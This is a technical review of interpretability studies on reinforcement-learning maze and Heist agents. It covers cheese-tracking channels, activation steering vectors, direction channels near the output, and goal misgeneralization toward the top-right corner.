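The count of eleven cheese-tracking channels depends on which mazes the researchers looked at and how clear a pattern had to be before they accepted it. A person looking for these channels will notice one with a bright spot on the cheese, but could easily overlook one that responds to cheese only in certain parts of the maze, or one that represents the cheese's position by a pattern spread over the whole grid. The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* raises a related concern, that researchers often assume, without checking, that their chosen examples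 represent the general case.

Several channels together can also carry information that no single channel does. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found signs of this in a maze network from the same set. They examined channels one at a time and found none in the first layer that was active specifically at the mouse or the cheese. In a deeper layer, some channels responded specifically to the mouse, but none to the cheese. They wondered whether the network was ignoring the cheese at that stage.

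The researchers then grouped the positions in a layer by their activations across all channels. In the first layer, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. So the network did distinguish the cheese there, but only a comparison across channels revealed it, just as yellow is recognisable only from the red, green and blue values together. The analysis was exploratory. The researchers partly corrected the groups by hand, and their comments on the cheese seem to come from a single maze.

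The method worked much less well at the layer that contains channel 55. One automatic procedure put most positions into a single group and each of the rest into its own group. Trim and Grayston could not work out what the network represents at this layer. They suggest that the network may store different kinds of information in different combinations of the same channels. If so, a cheese-tracking channel could belong to several combinations, which would be another way for it to carry information unrelated to cheese.

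Researchers can search for such combinations with linear probes like the one Filan trained to estimate the distance to the coin. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes on Sokoban agents to read the agent's plan for each square from all the channels at that position. In one agent, the probes were more accurate at later layers, but changing the activations along the probes' directions was very successful at the first layer. So the features that are easiest to read in a layer are not necessarily the best ones to change there, and the same may be true of channels chosen because their pictures are clear.

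The swaps don't correct for any of this, since they test only the channels that researchers have already chosen. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers using such methods may miss the real causal structure if they test the wrong hypotheses. Mini and colleagues found that moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than editing all eleven channels, which is evidence of further cheese-tracking circuits.

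## Steering the maze agent through its activations

Mini and colleagues also used the cheese-tracking channels to steer the agent to places without cheese. They set values in the channels by hand, without changing the network's weights. The earlier swaps between mazes had shown that these channels affect the agent's moves, but gave little evidence that they can attract it to a new place. In other experiments, they steered the agent with the difference between its activations for two mazes, which doesn't require knowing what any single channel does.

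### Setting one activation

In the simplest edit, the researchers run the network as far as the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, set channel 55's activation at one position of their choice to +5.5, and let the network finish its calculation. They do this at every step the mouse takes. The other 32,767 activations in the layer keep the values the network computed from the image. Channel 55 is normally at about +0.6 where the cheese is, so the edited activation is about nine times as strong as the channel's usual signal for cheese.

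To choose which activation to edit, the researchers stretch the channel's 16 × 16 grid over the game's 25 × 25 grid of squares. Each activation then covers about 1.6 squares in each direction, so neighbouring squares often share an activation, and an edit marks a small area rather than a single square. The game surrounds smaller mazes with solid wall to fill the grid, so only about 8 × 8 activations cover a 13 × 13 maze.

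In three of the paper's four main examples, the mouse went to the marked area and ignored the real cheese. The researchers applied the same edits to more mazes of the same size, with mixed results. When the marked area was far from the mouse's usual route, the mouse often went towards the top right instead, and in some mazes its most likely path did not change.

They chose 5.5 by trying a range of values on a single maze. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which compares ways of steering a small gridworld agent between two routes, sets the strength of its edits on separate validation data and includes random activation edits as a baseline. A similar baseline in the maze, such as +5.5 in a channel that doesn't track the cheese, would help show how much of the attraction is specific to channel 55.

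In another edit, the researchers set all of channel 55 to −0.2, except for a value of +5.6 at the target. The mouse followed the target about as well as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. The retargeting therefore doesn't depend on the detailed pattern of negative values in the channel, which supports the view that they are mostly noise. Editing channel 88 had a similar effect, but editing channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Channels that look alike to a person can evidently affect later layers differently.

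#### Editing several channels at once

Mini and colleagues also edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels together, using a value of +1.0 in each. A third version used +2.3 in seven of them (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113), which they call the effective channels. They tuned the size of the single-channel and eleven-channel edits for the best retargeting.

Changing a whole channel, rather than a single activation, can also redirect an agent. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that adding the same amount to every activation in one channel can completely change which object the Heist agent goes for.

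### Measuring how well retargeting works

To compare the edits, Mini and colleagues calculated a *normalized path probability* for every free square of a maze. If the direct path from the mouse's starting square to the target has t steps, and p₁, p₂, ..., p_t are the probabilities that the agent makes the correct move at each of them, then

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_t)^(1/t).

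This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a path has three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product, 0.324, is the chance that the agent walks the path directly. The score is higher, at 0.69, because it is the cube root of that product.

Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable. An agent with a probability of 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 whether the path has 3 steps or 30, although its chance of walking the path without a mistake falls from 73% to 4%. On a long path, however, the score can stay high even when the agent is likely to take a wrong turn. If the agent has a probability of 0.98 at 29 steps and 0.02 at the one junction that matters, its score is 0.86, while its chance of walking directly to the target is about 1%. The score can also understate how often an agent reaches the target, since the agent can step off the path, come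 back and still arrive.

The researchers used the first 100 mazes from their generator and removed the cheese to reduce variance. They edited the activations for one target square at a time and calculated the score for each. The averages below are for 13 × 13 mazes.

| What marks the target | Average score over all free squares |
|---|---|
| Channel 55 set to +5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven channels set to +2.3 | Between the other two edits |
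| Eleven channels set to +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Nothing (unmodified agent) | Shown only as a map |
| Real cheese on the target | Shown only as a map |

The maps colour each square of a maze by its score. They show that the unmodified agent already scores well on squares along its usual route, that the edits extend the high-scoring area, and that real cheese extends it further. Without average scores for the unmodified agent and for real cheese, it's hard to say whether 0.647 is a large effect, because an agent that walks towards the top right will get high scores for many squares it would have passed anyway.

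*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem. The researchers steer a robot-control model from one object to another, such as from a banana to an apple. They then compare how far the robot's planned movement shifts under steering with how far it shifts under activation patching, where activations from another run replace the originals. Both shifts are relative to the unmodified model, and 100% means that steering moves the endpoint as far as patching does, in the same direction. A version for the maze would be

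(score with edit − score of unmodified agent) / (score with real cheese − score of unmodified agent).

In an example with invented figures, if the unmodified agent scored 0.50 and real cheese raised the score to 0.80, editing channel 55 would achieve 49% of the effect of real cheese, and editing all eleven channels would achieve 65%.

Mini and colleagues also divided each square's score under the seven-channel edit by its score in the unmodified agent, then averaged these ratios over squares at the same distance from the route to the corner. The average was above 1 at every distance, so the edit generally makes the agent more likely to go towards the target, wherever it is.

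### Targets far from the route to the corner

The agent is much easier to steer to squares on or near the path from the start to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score is about 0.9 for squares on this path, below 0.3 for squares about 25 steps from it, and around 0.2 for squares farther away.

Part of the reason is the number of moves the agent has to make against its usual tendency. Suppose a target is ten steps along the usual route and then ten steps down a side branch, where the agent tends to turn back. If the probability of stepping towards the target is 0.9 at each step on the usual route and 0.1 at each step on the branch, the agent's score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A longer branch lowers the score further. Trim and Grayston report that their maze agent moved consistently towards the top right even when it had no explicit goal, so removing the cheese from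 the maze doesn't remove the competing tendency.

The other reason is that the agent often ignores real cheese in these places. These failures are therefore compatible with the label "cheese", as with the swaps from mazes with cheese in the bottom right. But they count against a description such as "the agent goes wherever channel 55 is active", because if that were true, retargeting should work everywhere.

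Scores for all three edits also fall as mazes get larger. Turner, a co-author of the maze paper, had written earlier, in the 2023 post *Maze-solving agents*, that the agent seemed harder to retarget in small mazes. Both observations may be right. In a small maze, no square is far from the usual route, so the unmodified agent scores well and an edit can change little. In a large maze, an edit can send the mouse somewhere quite different, but the average score can still be mediocre because many squares are hard to reach.

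### Does the network track the cheese in other ways?

Editing the eleven channels retargets the agent less effectively than moving the cheese does. If these channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese, the two methods should work about equally well, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they haven't identified.

That is plausible, but the edits may instead be poor imitations of cheese. Real cheese produces a patch of positive activations in each channel, and the patch's strength and shape can vary between channels. The edit sets one activation in each of the eleven channels to the same value. Even if these channels carried all the network's information about the cheese, such a crude signal might be less effective than the real one.

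For a closer comparison, researchers could swap in the eleven channels' natural activations from the same maze with cheese on the target. If the score were still lower than with real cheese, the missing information would have to come from the other 117 channels. Mini and colleagues did not calculate path scores for their own swaps.

*Editing the Goal* (2026) describes a way to extend such a test in stages, using a robot-control model that receives a written instruction and camera images. To see how much of the goal information lies outside the word that names the goal, the researchers first replace the activations for that word, then also those for the rest of the instruction, and finally those for the camera images too. A similar procedure in the maze network could begin with the eleven channels and add others until the effect matched that of real cheese.

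Other evidence also suggests that the information is spread across channels. Setting channel 55 to zero throughout reliably weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese in dozens of mazes, but only slightly, and the researchers noticed no other change in its behaviour. Other channels seem to make up for most of the loss. Editing more channels at a strength of +1.0 also worked better than editing channel 55 alone at +5.5. The eleven channels alone could explain both results, but together the results show that no single channel has sole control over whether the agent goes to the cheese.

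### The cheese vector

A steering vector doesn't require choosing channels at all. For the *cheese vector*, the researchers run the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without it, with the mouse on its starting square both times. If A stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer,

cheese vector = A(maze with cheese, mouse at start) − A(maze without cheese, mouse at start).

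They then multiply the vector by a number α and add it to the activations at every step of the run:

new activations = A(current image) + α × cheese vector.

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and +1 adds it. Other values of α made no appreciable difference. Turner writes that they chose the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and picking the one that gave interesting results, so the choice depended on the effect they were looking for.

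On the starting square, subtraction is bound to work, because it turns the activations with cheese into exactly those without it. On other squares, whether it works depends on how the network responds to the cheese as the mouse moves. For example, two activations at the start might be (0.6, 1.0) with cheese and (−0.2, 1.0) without it, which makes the vector (0.8, 0). If the activations with cheese are later (0.6, 0.3), subtracting the vector gives (−0.2, 0.3). This matches a maze without cheese only if the cheese still contributes (0.8, 0). If the mouse is now beside the cheese and the cheese contributes (0.5, 0.2), the activations without cheese would be (0.1, 0.1), so the subtraction has removed too much from the first activation and too little from the second.

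*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a second, smaller policy that calculates a new edit at every step from the state of the robot and its surroundings. The cheese vector, by contrast, stays the same throughout a run, so its success in most of the mazes suggests that the cheese's contribution at this layer varies fairly little with the mouse's position.

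#### Results in 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues computed the vector separately for each of 100 mazes and tested it at the mazes' decision squares. Subtracting it reduced the median probability of the move towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the move towards the top right rose substantially, while the probability of other actions hardly changed. Subtraction noticeably raised the probability of going for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

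Subtracting the cheese vector has a specific effect on cheese-seeking that general damage to the network doesn't explain. When the researchers added random numbers of similar size to the same activations in one maze, the agent's moves became somewhat incoherent. After they subtracted the cheese vector, however, the agent still navigated competently and usually headed for the top right.

Turner also tried the technique on the other maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, after estimating an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on all the agents that go out of their way for cheese, although the result for n = 2 was somewhat ambiguous because that agent rarely does. The n = 1 agent never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The n = 14 agent seemed to avoid the cheese slightly after the subtraction, and Turner suggests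 that a smaller coefficient might work better for it.

#### Similar to hiding the cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. For the mazes from seeds 0 and 12, the agent's action probabilities throughout the maze are practically the same in both cases. For the maze from seed 7 they differ, so describing the subtraction as hiding the cheese from the agent is a good approximation but incomplete. One possible explanation is that the cheese's contribution changes with the mouse's position, as in the two-activation example, but the researchers don't test this.

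The vector also works in other mazes, but only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. A vector from the maze of seed 0 made the agent ignore the cheese in the maze of seed 795, which has different walls and colours but the cheese at the same position in the image. It had no effect in the maze of seed 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues found that the vector transfers if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

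This limit fits the coarse grid of the channels. A distance of two maze squares spans only about 1.3 activations, so the patches for the two cheese positions overlap, and subtracting one removes much of the other. Patches farther apart don't overlap. A vector that reduced the agent's interest in cheese generally would have worked wherever the cheese was, so "cheese at this place" is a more accurate label than "cheese".

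### The top-right vector

To make a *top-right vector*, Turner started from an observation by Peli Grietzer, another of the researchers. The agent is more strongly attracted to the top right when it can reach a square close to the extreme top-right corner of the game grid. In many mazes, walls block that corner, and the highest reachable square on the right is lower down. Turner therefore edited a maze to add a corridor to the corner and compared the activations before and after:

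top-right vector = A(maze with path to the corner, mouse at start) − A(original maze, mouse at start).

The cheese, if any, is the same in both mazes. The paper's main text reverses this subtraction and leaves the cheese out of the edited maze. Its appendix and Turner's original post both subtract the original maze's activations from the edited maze's, and this order fits the results. With the main text's formula, adding the vector would remove the signal for the corridor and add the signal for the cheese, which is not a sensible way to attract the agent to the corner.

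Turner found that an empty square in the corner was not enough without a corridor leading to it. This suggests that the useful part of the vector comes from the connected path and not from the corner square alone, although a corridor also adds more open squares to the image than a single gap does.

Adding the vector in the 100 test mazes increased the probability of the move towards the top-right corner at the decision square. Subtracting it did not reduce that probability. In some mazes the unmodified agent stopped short of the corner, and adding the vector made it continue to the corner. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had none in one 3 × 3 maze.

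#### Vectors from other mazes

The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector. One made from the seed 0 maze took the agent to the corner in the seed 2 maze. With the same vector in the seed 28 maze, the agent generally tended to go up and then right but did not quite reach the corner.

A vector from the 3 × 3 maze attracted the agent to the centre of a much larger maze. Turner doesn't explain this, but the layout of the images may explain it. The game places small mazes in the middle of the grid, so the top-right corner of a 3 × 3 maze is near the centre of the image. If the vector represents an open path at that place in the image, adding it to the agent's activations in a large maze should attract the agent to the centre, as it did. The agent should have gone to the top right if the vector represented "go to the top right" regardless of position.

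This is one example, and the two activations may differ in more than the path. But it suggests that the top-right vector, like the cheese vector, is tied to a location. It may transfer more easily just because the top-right corner is in much the same place in most large mazes, while the cheese can be anywhere.

### Why each vector works in only one direction

The researchers first thought the cheese vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese. If so, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more often, but it did not. They found it more plausible that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting the vector would then remove the signal that cheese is there, and adding it would strengthen a signal the network already has.

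The way they made the vector also favours this explanation. The two images behind it show the mouse on the same square and differ only in whether the cheese is present, so the difference between them is more likely to capture what the network detects in the images. The baseline methods in *Policy Gradient Steering* instead compare activations from successful runs along one route with those from successful runs along the other, which is more likely to capture whatever makes an agent choose a route.

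The high starting probability can explain only part of the missing effect. With a median of 0.81, the probability couldn't rise much in many mazes, but the n = 5 agent often ignores the cheese, and in those mazes it could have risen a lot. Detecting the cheese more strongly doesn't seem to be enough to change the agent's choice there.

This result may differ from the retargeting experiments, where a value of 5.5 in channel 55 worked better than the natural 0.6, because the two edits start from different situations. When real cheese is present, all the channels that respond to it are already active, so strengthening them may make little difference. In retargeting, there is no cheese at the target, and one activation in one channel has to substitute for all of them, so it may need to be unusually large. Adding the cheese vector to a maze without cheese would be a useful test, because if the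 label "cheese at this place" is right, the agent should go to the empty square.

The explanation may not apply to every network. Adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the n = 6 agent, at least in the maze from seed 0, so a stronger signal for visible cheese apparently still has some effect in that agent.

The top-right vector has the opposite asymmetry, and a similar explanation works. Most test mazes have no path to the extreme top-right corner, so adding the vector introduces a signal for a path that isn't there, while subtracting it has little effect because the signal is already absent. "Open path to the extreme top right" would therefore describe the vector better than "top-right", which suggests a control that researchers can turn up or down.

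Mini and colleagues instead hypothesize that the policy tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, so the lack of an effect is evidence against their hypothesis. That evidence isn't decisive, because many of the network's layers set negative values to zero, and a signal already at zero can't fall further. Turner found both asymmetries puzzling and did not explain them in the post.

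A better test would be to subtract the vector in a maze that has a path to the corner. If the vector represents the path, the agent should become less attracted to the corner, because there is now a signal to remove. This has to happen on the starting square of the maze used to make the vector, since subtraction restores the activations of the original maze, so the test is informative only on other squares or in other mazes.

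### Using both vectors together

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produces both effects. In Mini and colleagues' example, the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the extreme top right. They were surprised that the two changes did not interfere, since training had never exposed the network to either.

The combination is easier to understand if the vectors represent "cheese here" and "open path there". The edited activations resemble those for a maze that has no cheese but has a path to the corner. Such a maze is not unusual, although the network never trained without cheese. The result doesn't show that the two signals are entirely separate. Turner describes the effects as roughly additive, and in the paper's heading for this result, the vectors only "sometimes" do not interfere.

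### Values outside the normal range

An edit with a value of +5.5 shows that later layers respond to channel 55 and that a strong signal there can pull the agent towards the matching place, but not that the channel has this effect at its usual strength. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a − 2), where a is the activation in channel 55. The unit outputs 0 at the natural value of 0.6, but 3.5 at 5.5. An edit could then redirect the agent through a unit that channel 55 never activates in response to real cheese.

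Three of the other experiments stay closer to normal play. The swaps between mazes affected the agent's choices using only activations that the network had computed. The eleven-channel edit uses +1.0, not far above the usual 0.6 in channel 55, and retargets the agent better than +5.5 in one channel. Subtracting the cheese vector often makes the agent behave as if the maze had no cheese. These results make it unlikely that the retargeting is only a side effect of an extreme value. They don't establish how much channel 55 contributes on its own, but setting it to zero has only a slight effect, which suggests that its contribution is small.

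Failures at extreme strengths are also hard to interpret. Turner added the top-right vector in the maze of seed 0 at several strengths. At 0.5 it had a minor effect, and at 1 it strongly attracted the agent to the corner. At 10 most of the agent's moves were close to normal, but it was more likely to go up when in the rightmost column. At 20 the agent became much more likely to go down or left, away from the top-right corner. However, an edit twenty times the size of the original difference takes the activations far from anything in training, so this result is weak evidence about what the vector represents at ordinary strength.

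## Channels near the output that encode directions

The cheese-tracking channels mark a location in the maze, which the network must convert into a move. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (July 2023), Jan Betley studied the same n = 5 agent and found channels in its last convolutional layer that correspond to directions, such as "up" or "right". These channels point toward the cheese when it is in its training region, but when it is elsewhere they often point toward the top-right corner, and the agent usually moves in the direction they indicate.

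### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley made two mazes that were identical except for the position of one wall. In the first, the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese, and in the second it had to go right. A part of the network that has the same activations for both mazes can't carry the information that distinguishes "up" from "right" here, but a part whose activations differ a lot might.

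Whether an activation differs a lot between the two mazes in a pair depends on how much it normally varies. Betley suggests a systematic search that compares each activation's difference between the two mazes with its standard deviation over many random mazes. A difference of 10 would stand out in an activation that usually varies by 2, but not in one that varies by 20.

Channel 121 showed the strongest effect. Betley summed its activations to get one number per maze. Activations can't cancel each other out in this sum because the layer's last step sets negative values to zero. The sum discards the positions of the activations, but Betley checked these and found only that high values occur around the mouse. In a cheese-tracking channel, by contrast, the position of the bright spot is the useful information.

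Betley then rotated the pair of mazes by quarter turns, which gave eight mazes, two for each direction. The sums for channel 121 and another channel, 21, were as follows.

| Way to the cheese | Channel 121 | Channel 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 36.7 and 35.3 | 0.0 and 0.6 |
| Right | 1.9 and 10.4 | 0.8 and 0.0 |
| Down | 6.1 and 1.4 | 34.5 and 28.3 |
| Left | 1.7 and 2.4 | 22.8 and 32.1 |

Channel 121 has high activation only when the path to the cheese goes up. Channel 21 has high activation when the path goes down or left, so one channel can encode more than one direction.

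### The same channel with the cheese moved

Eight versions of one drawing could share some peculiarity, so Betley also tested random 25 × 25 mazes, 1,000 with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 block and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In both groups, the sum in channel 121 tended to be high when the cheese was up from the mouse. When the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost certain to be up from the mouse in the first group, but not in the second.

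Betley next put the mouse on the decision square and kept only mazes in which the sum was above 30. Betley then recorded whether the agent's most probable move was up, and whether the cheese or the corner lay in that direction, as one of them always did in these mazes. The table shows the results as percentages, with results from the same test for channel 73, which corresponds to "right".

| Channel and cheese position | Agent follows channel, towards cheese | Agent follows channel, towards corner | Agent goes another way, cheese was in channel's direction | Agent goes another way, corner was in channel's direction |
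|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), cheese in the block | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 (right), cheese in the block | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 (right), cheese elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

With the cheese outside the block, the agent still went up in 95.1% of the mazes where channel 121's sum was high. In most of those mazes, going up took it away from the cheese. Betley interprets this to mean that the network's last two layers, which are fully connected, learned to treat a high sum as a sign that the path to the cheese is up, and still do so when the path goes another way.

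The results for channel 73 were so similar that Betley checked three times for a mistake. The game treats "up" and "right" alike, since reflecting a maze across the diagonal from the start to the top-right corner swaps them and leaves the start and that corner in place. Even so, training doesn't usually produce such closely matching channels.

#### What the percentages leave out

The 60.4% shows that channel 121 is often high when only the corner lies up, which a channel for the way to the cheese should not be. It doesn't show that the channel responds more to the corner than to the cheese, because Betley doesn't give the corner's share among all such mazes. When the cheese can be anywhere, the way up from a decision square may lead to the corner more often than to the cheese. If it led to the corner in 70% of all such mazes, the corner's share of 60.9% among mazes with a high sum would mean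 that a high sum made the cheese more likely.

The contrast between the two groups may also be exaggerated, because Betley did not control for distance. Decision squares are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the block, and a network might find the right direction more reliably over a short path. Betley also found that channel 121 is less likely to encode the direction to the cheese the farther the cheese is from the corner, which matches the behavioural statistics of Mini and colleagues.

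### Three possible labels

"Way to the cheese", "way to the corner" and "go up" are all plausible labels for channel 121. They are indistinguishable for most of a training run because the cheese is near the corner and a single path leads towards both. When that path goes up, all three labels predict a high sum.

"Go up" is the best of three candidate labels for channel 121. Even in training-like mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge at a decision square. When the channel's sum was high there, the cheese almost always lay up and the corner did not, so "way to the corner" is a poor label. The agent went up in 99.7% of these cases. Moving the cheese out of the block showed that "way to the cheese" is also a poor label, and the agent went up in 95.1% of those cases.

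"Go up" describes the channel's effect but not what activates it, and the agent doesn't go up in every maze. Trim and Grayston tested this in a maze they drew by hand, where the mouse could go up or left, and left brought it closer to the top-right corner. The agent they studied chose left with a probability of 96%. This is only one maze, but it suggests that the network computes a route and doesn't just favour "up". The most accurate description of channel 121 may therefore be that it pushes the agent up and becomes active when the way to the cheese, or sometimes the way to the corner, leads up.

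### Zeroing channel 121

So far, the evidence is only a correlation between the channel and the agent's moves. To test whether the channel causes those moves, Betley set all its activations to zero and ran the agent on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up in these mazes, so Betley predicted that it would find the cheese *more* often without a channel that often pushes it up. The mazes were 15 × 15 because the agent hardly ever finds cheese in that corner of a 25 × 25 maze.

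Each maze was played by both versions of the agent, and the table sorts the mazes by the two outcomes.

| Percentage of mazes | Original found the cheese | Original did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 121 zeroed, found the cheese | 36.6 | 15.7 |
| Channel 121 zeroed, did not find it | 3.5 | 42.2 |

The first column sums to the original agent's success rate, 40.1%. The first row sums to the rate with the channel zeroed, 52.3%, so the prediction was right.

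The edited agent got the cheese in 15.7% of mazes where the original agent missed it (gains) and missed it in 3.5% where the original got it (losses), for a net improvement of 12.2 percentage points. Because the agent's moves are partly random, some outcomes would differ even without the edit, but gains and losses should then be about equally common. The actual counts, 157 gains and 35 losses, are far too uneven for that. The four cells add up to only 98%, which leaves 20 mazes unaccounted for. Even if all 20 were losses, the original agent's rate would rise to 42.1%, still well below the edited agent's 52.3%.

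This is good evidence that channel 121 affects where the agent goes, and that its effect is usually harmful in these mazes. But in 42.2% of them, the agent missed the cheese with or without the channel, so channel 121 is far from the only reason it fails.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the specific label "go up". Zeroing a channel might make the agent wander more from its usual route, which could also help it find cheese in an unusual corner. Betley doesn't report zeroing other channels in the same mazes, which would provide a baseline. Another useful check would be to put the cheese in the top-left corner, which the agent has to go up to reach. If channel 121 encodes "go up", zeroing it should make the agent find the cheese less often, but if zeroing it only makes the agent wander more, the agent might find the cheese more often.

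### Betley's hypothesis of competing components

Betley proposes that the network contains separate components, including channel 121, that each respond to different inputs and add support for a particular move. When a component is active, its move sometimes leads to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The last layers add up the support for each move, and the agent makes the move with the larger total.

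For example, suppose the corner is up and the cheese is to the right. If two components push up with strengths of 3 and 2, and another pushes right with a strength of 4, the agent goes up because the total upward push is 5. Without the component of strength 3, it would go right, toward the cheese. On this view, zeroing channel 121 helped in some mazes because it changed which direction had the strongest total push, and it made no difference in others because the same direction was still strongest.

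One reader compared this to *shard theory*, which describes an agent as a collection of motivational circuits that are active in different situations and together determine what it does. Betley agreed that the description fits.

The results are equally consistent with earlier layers determining a destination or direction and channel 121 only passing it on. Zeroing the channel would still change the agent's moves in that case, even though the choice between cheese and corner happens in the earlier layers.

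Betley's percentages give some support to this second account. The agent can't go up and right at once, so whenever channels 121 and 73 are both above 30, it must go against at least one of them. With the cheese outside the block, it went against channel 121 in 4.9% of the mazes where that channel was high, and against channel 73 in 2%. If the two channels are high about equally often, they can be high together in at most about 7% of those mazes. The two channels therefore rarely push strongly at the same time. They may still compete at lower strengths, or other channels may oppose them.

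The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied clearly divides its channels in this way. Its path channels store the moves it will make later. Four other channels, one for each direction, hold only the next move, at the agent's own square, much as channel 121 is active around the mouse. Four more spread that move over the whole grid, where the final layers read it. The researchers could change the agent's move in about 99% of cases by editing these last two groups. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the agent solved 57.6% fewer puzzles. It solved only 10.5% fewer when they did the same to the non-path channels, including the next-move channels. A channel can therefore have almost complete control over the next move and hold very little of the plan behind it. It is unknown whether channel 121 is like this, because nobody has traced what activates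 it.

### Why the corner still has a pull

Betley's hypothesis, if right, leaves open why components become active on the way to the corner. In what the post calls a "wild guess", Betley suggests that the agent may have learned early in training to go to the top-right corner, and later begun to learn to go to the cheese. Training would then have stopped once the agent succeeded every time, before the old goal was fully removed.

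Training would also have done little to remove it, since heading for the corner does so little harm in the training mazes.

Later work supports the order of events in a simpler game. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents on a grid without inner walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the rest. Many agents went through three stages, with fairly sudden changes between them:

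1. They moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. They headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way.
3. They went straight to the cheese.

Under some training settings, the agents skipped the second stage. The researchers also estimated the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a network's solution is. Its average over 25 agents rose from about 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. In their theory, the rise occurs because learning favours a simple, lower-scoring policy until there is enough experience to justify a more complex one.

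These results make it more plausible that the n = 5 agent sought the corner first, although it was trained with a different algorithm, in real mazes, and with the cheese always near the corner. They don't show that any of the earlier solution remains in the network. Elliott and colleagues argue that a change of stage can replace the underlying algorithm rather than just add to it, which would leave less of the old goal behind. Testing Betley's guess would require saved copies of the maze network from different points in training, to see whether channel 121 pointed to the corner before it pointed to the cheese.

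### How much rests on two channels

Betley lists the ten channels with the largest effects and assigns each a direction based on the eight rotated mazes. Four are at least partly "up" channels (121, 35, 71 and 7), and the others cover the remaining directions. This channel 7 is unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel 7 in an earlier layer. Betley confirmed the labels in random mazes only for channels 121 and 73, so the other eight labels are provisional.

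Zeroing sixteen of the most important channels together greatly changed the agent's action probabilities, but in the example Betley shows, the mouse would still go to the cheese rather than the top right. Betley concludes that the information is spread over many channels. This result would also be expected if the channels encode directions rather than targets, because removing pushes in every direction would not necessarily favour either destination.

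Zeroing is a questionable test for some of these channels, as Betley acknowledges. Channel 121 is often close to zero in normal play, so zeroing it keeps it within its normal range. The sum for channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55 and never reaches zero, so zeroing it gives the last layers an input they never received in training. Replacing each channel with its average value would disturb the last layers less.

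The way the game builds its mazes may also have made the direction channels unusually clear. Squares with two even coordinates are always open, and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. On an open square between two of the permanently open ones, the mouse can move only up and down or only left and right. Betley wonders whether the network treats these two kinds of open square separately, and whether a clear "go up" channel would exist at all if the mazes were more random.

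## An agent that must choose among several targets

The maze agent has only one rewarded object, so its network never has to distinguish between targets. In Heist, the player must visit several targets in a fixed order. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis, supervised by Jonathan Shock, on how a Heist agent selects among them. The thesis extends the maze work of Mini and colleagues, who found separate cheese-tracking channels. In the Heist agent, the same channels respond to every target, but at different strengths.

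### The Heist agent

A full Heist level is a maze containing a blue, a green and a red key, locked doors in the same three colours, and a gem. The agent must collect the blue key, then the green and the red, before it can reach the gem. Some levels have fewer keys, and in the simplest the agent just walks to the gem.

The Cape Town researchers used a network with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, following the CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues. They trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps and saved 60 copies during training. The small network could not learn the game from the usual 200 to 500 fixed levels, so they gave it unlimited levels. It then earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

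The levels varied without limit, but the order of the keys never changed. To see what the agent would do when the order didn't matter, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Going for the blue key had been the right move in every training level that had one. The Keys and Chests agents similarly collected keys they didn't need.

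### The same channels for every target

The researchers used a T-shaped maze to compare the network's responses to the four objects. The agent started at the base and walked through the maze once. At each step, the researchers made four versions of the image that differed only in the object at the end of the arm, and recorded the average activation of each channel.

The four averages rose and fell together as the agent walked, with a roughly constant gap between them. If the network had a "blue key" channel, its average should have been high for the blue key and low for the other objects. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last two convolutional layers. The researchers conclude that the network distinguishes the objects by how strongly a shared set of channels responds.

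The correlations alone are weak evidence for strength coding. All four versions share the same walls and agent positions, so a channel that responded mainly to the agent would also produce nearly identical curves. Correlation also ignores constant gaps, so the sequences 2, 4, 6 and 12, 14, 16 have a correlation of 1. The stronger evidence is the gap between the curves, which can come only from the object because nothing else in the image changed.

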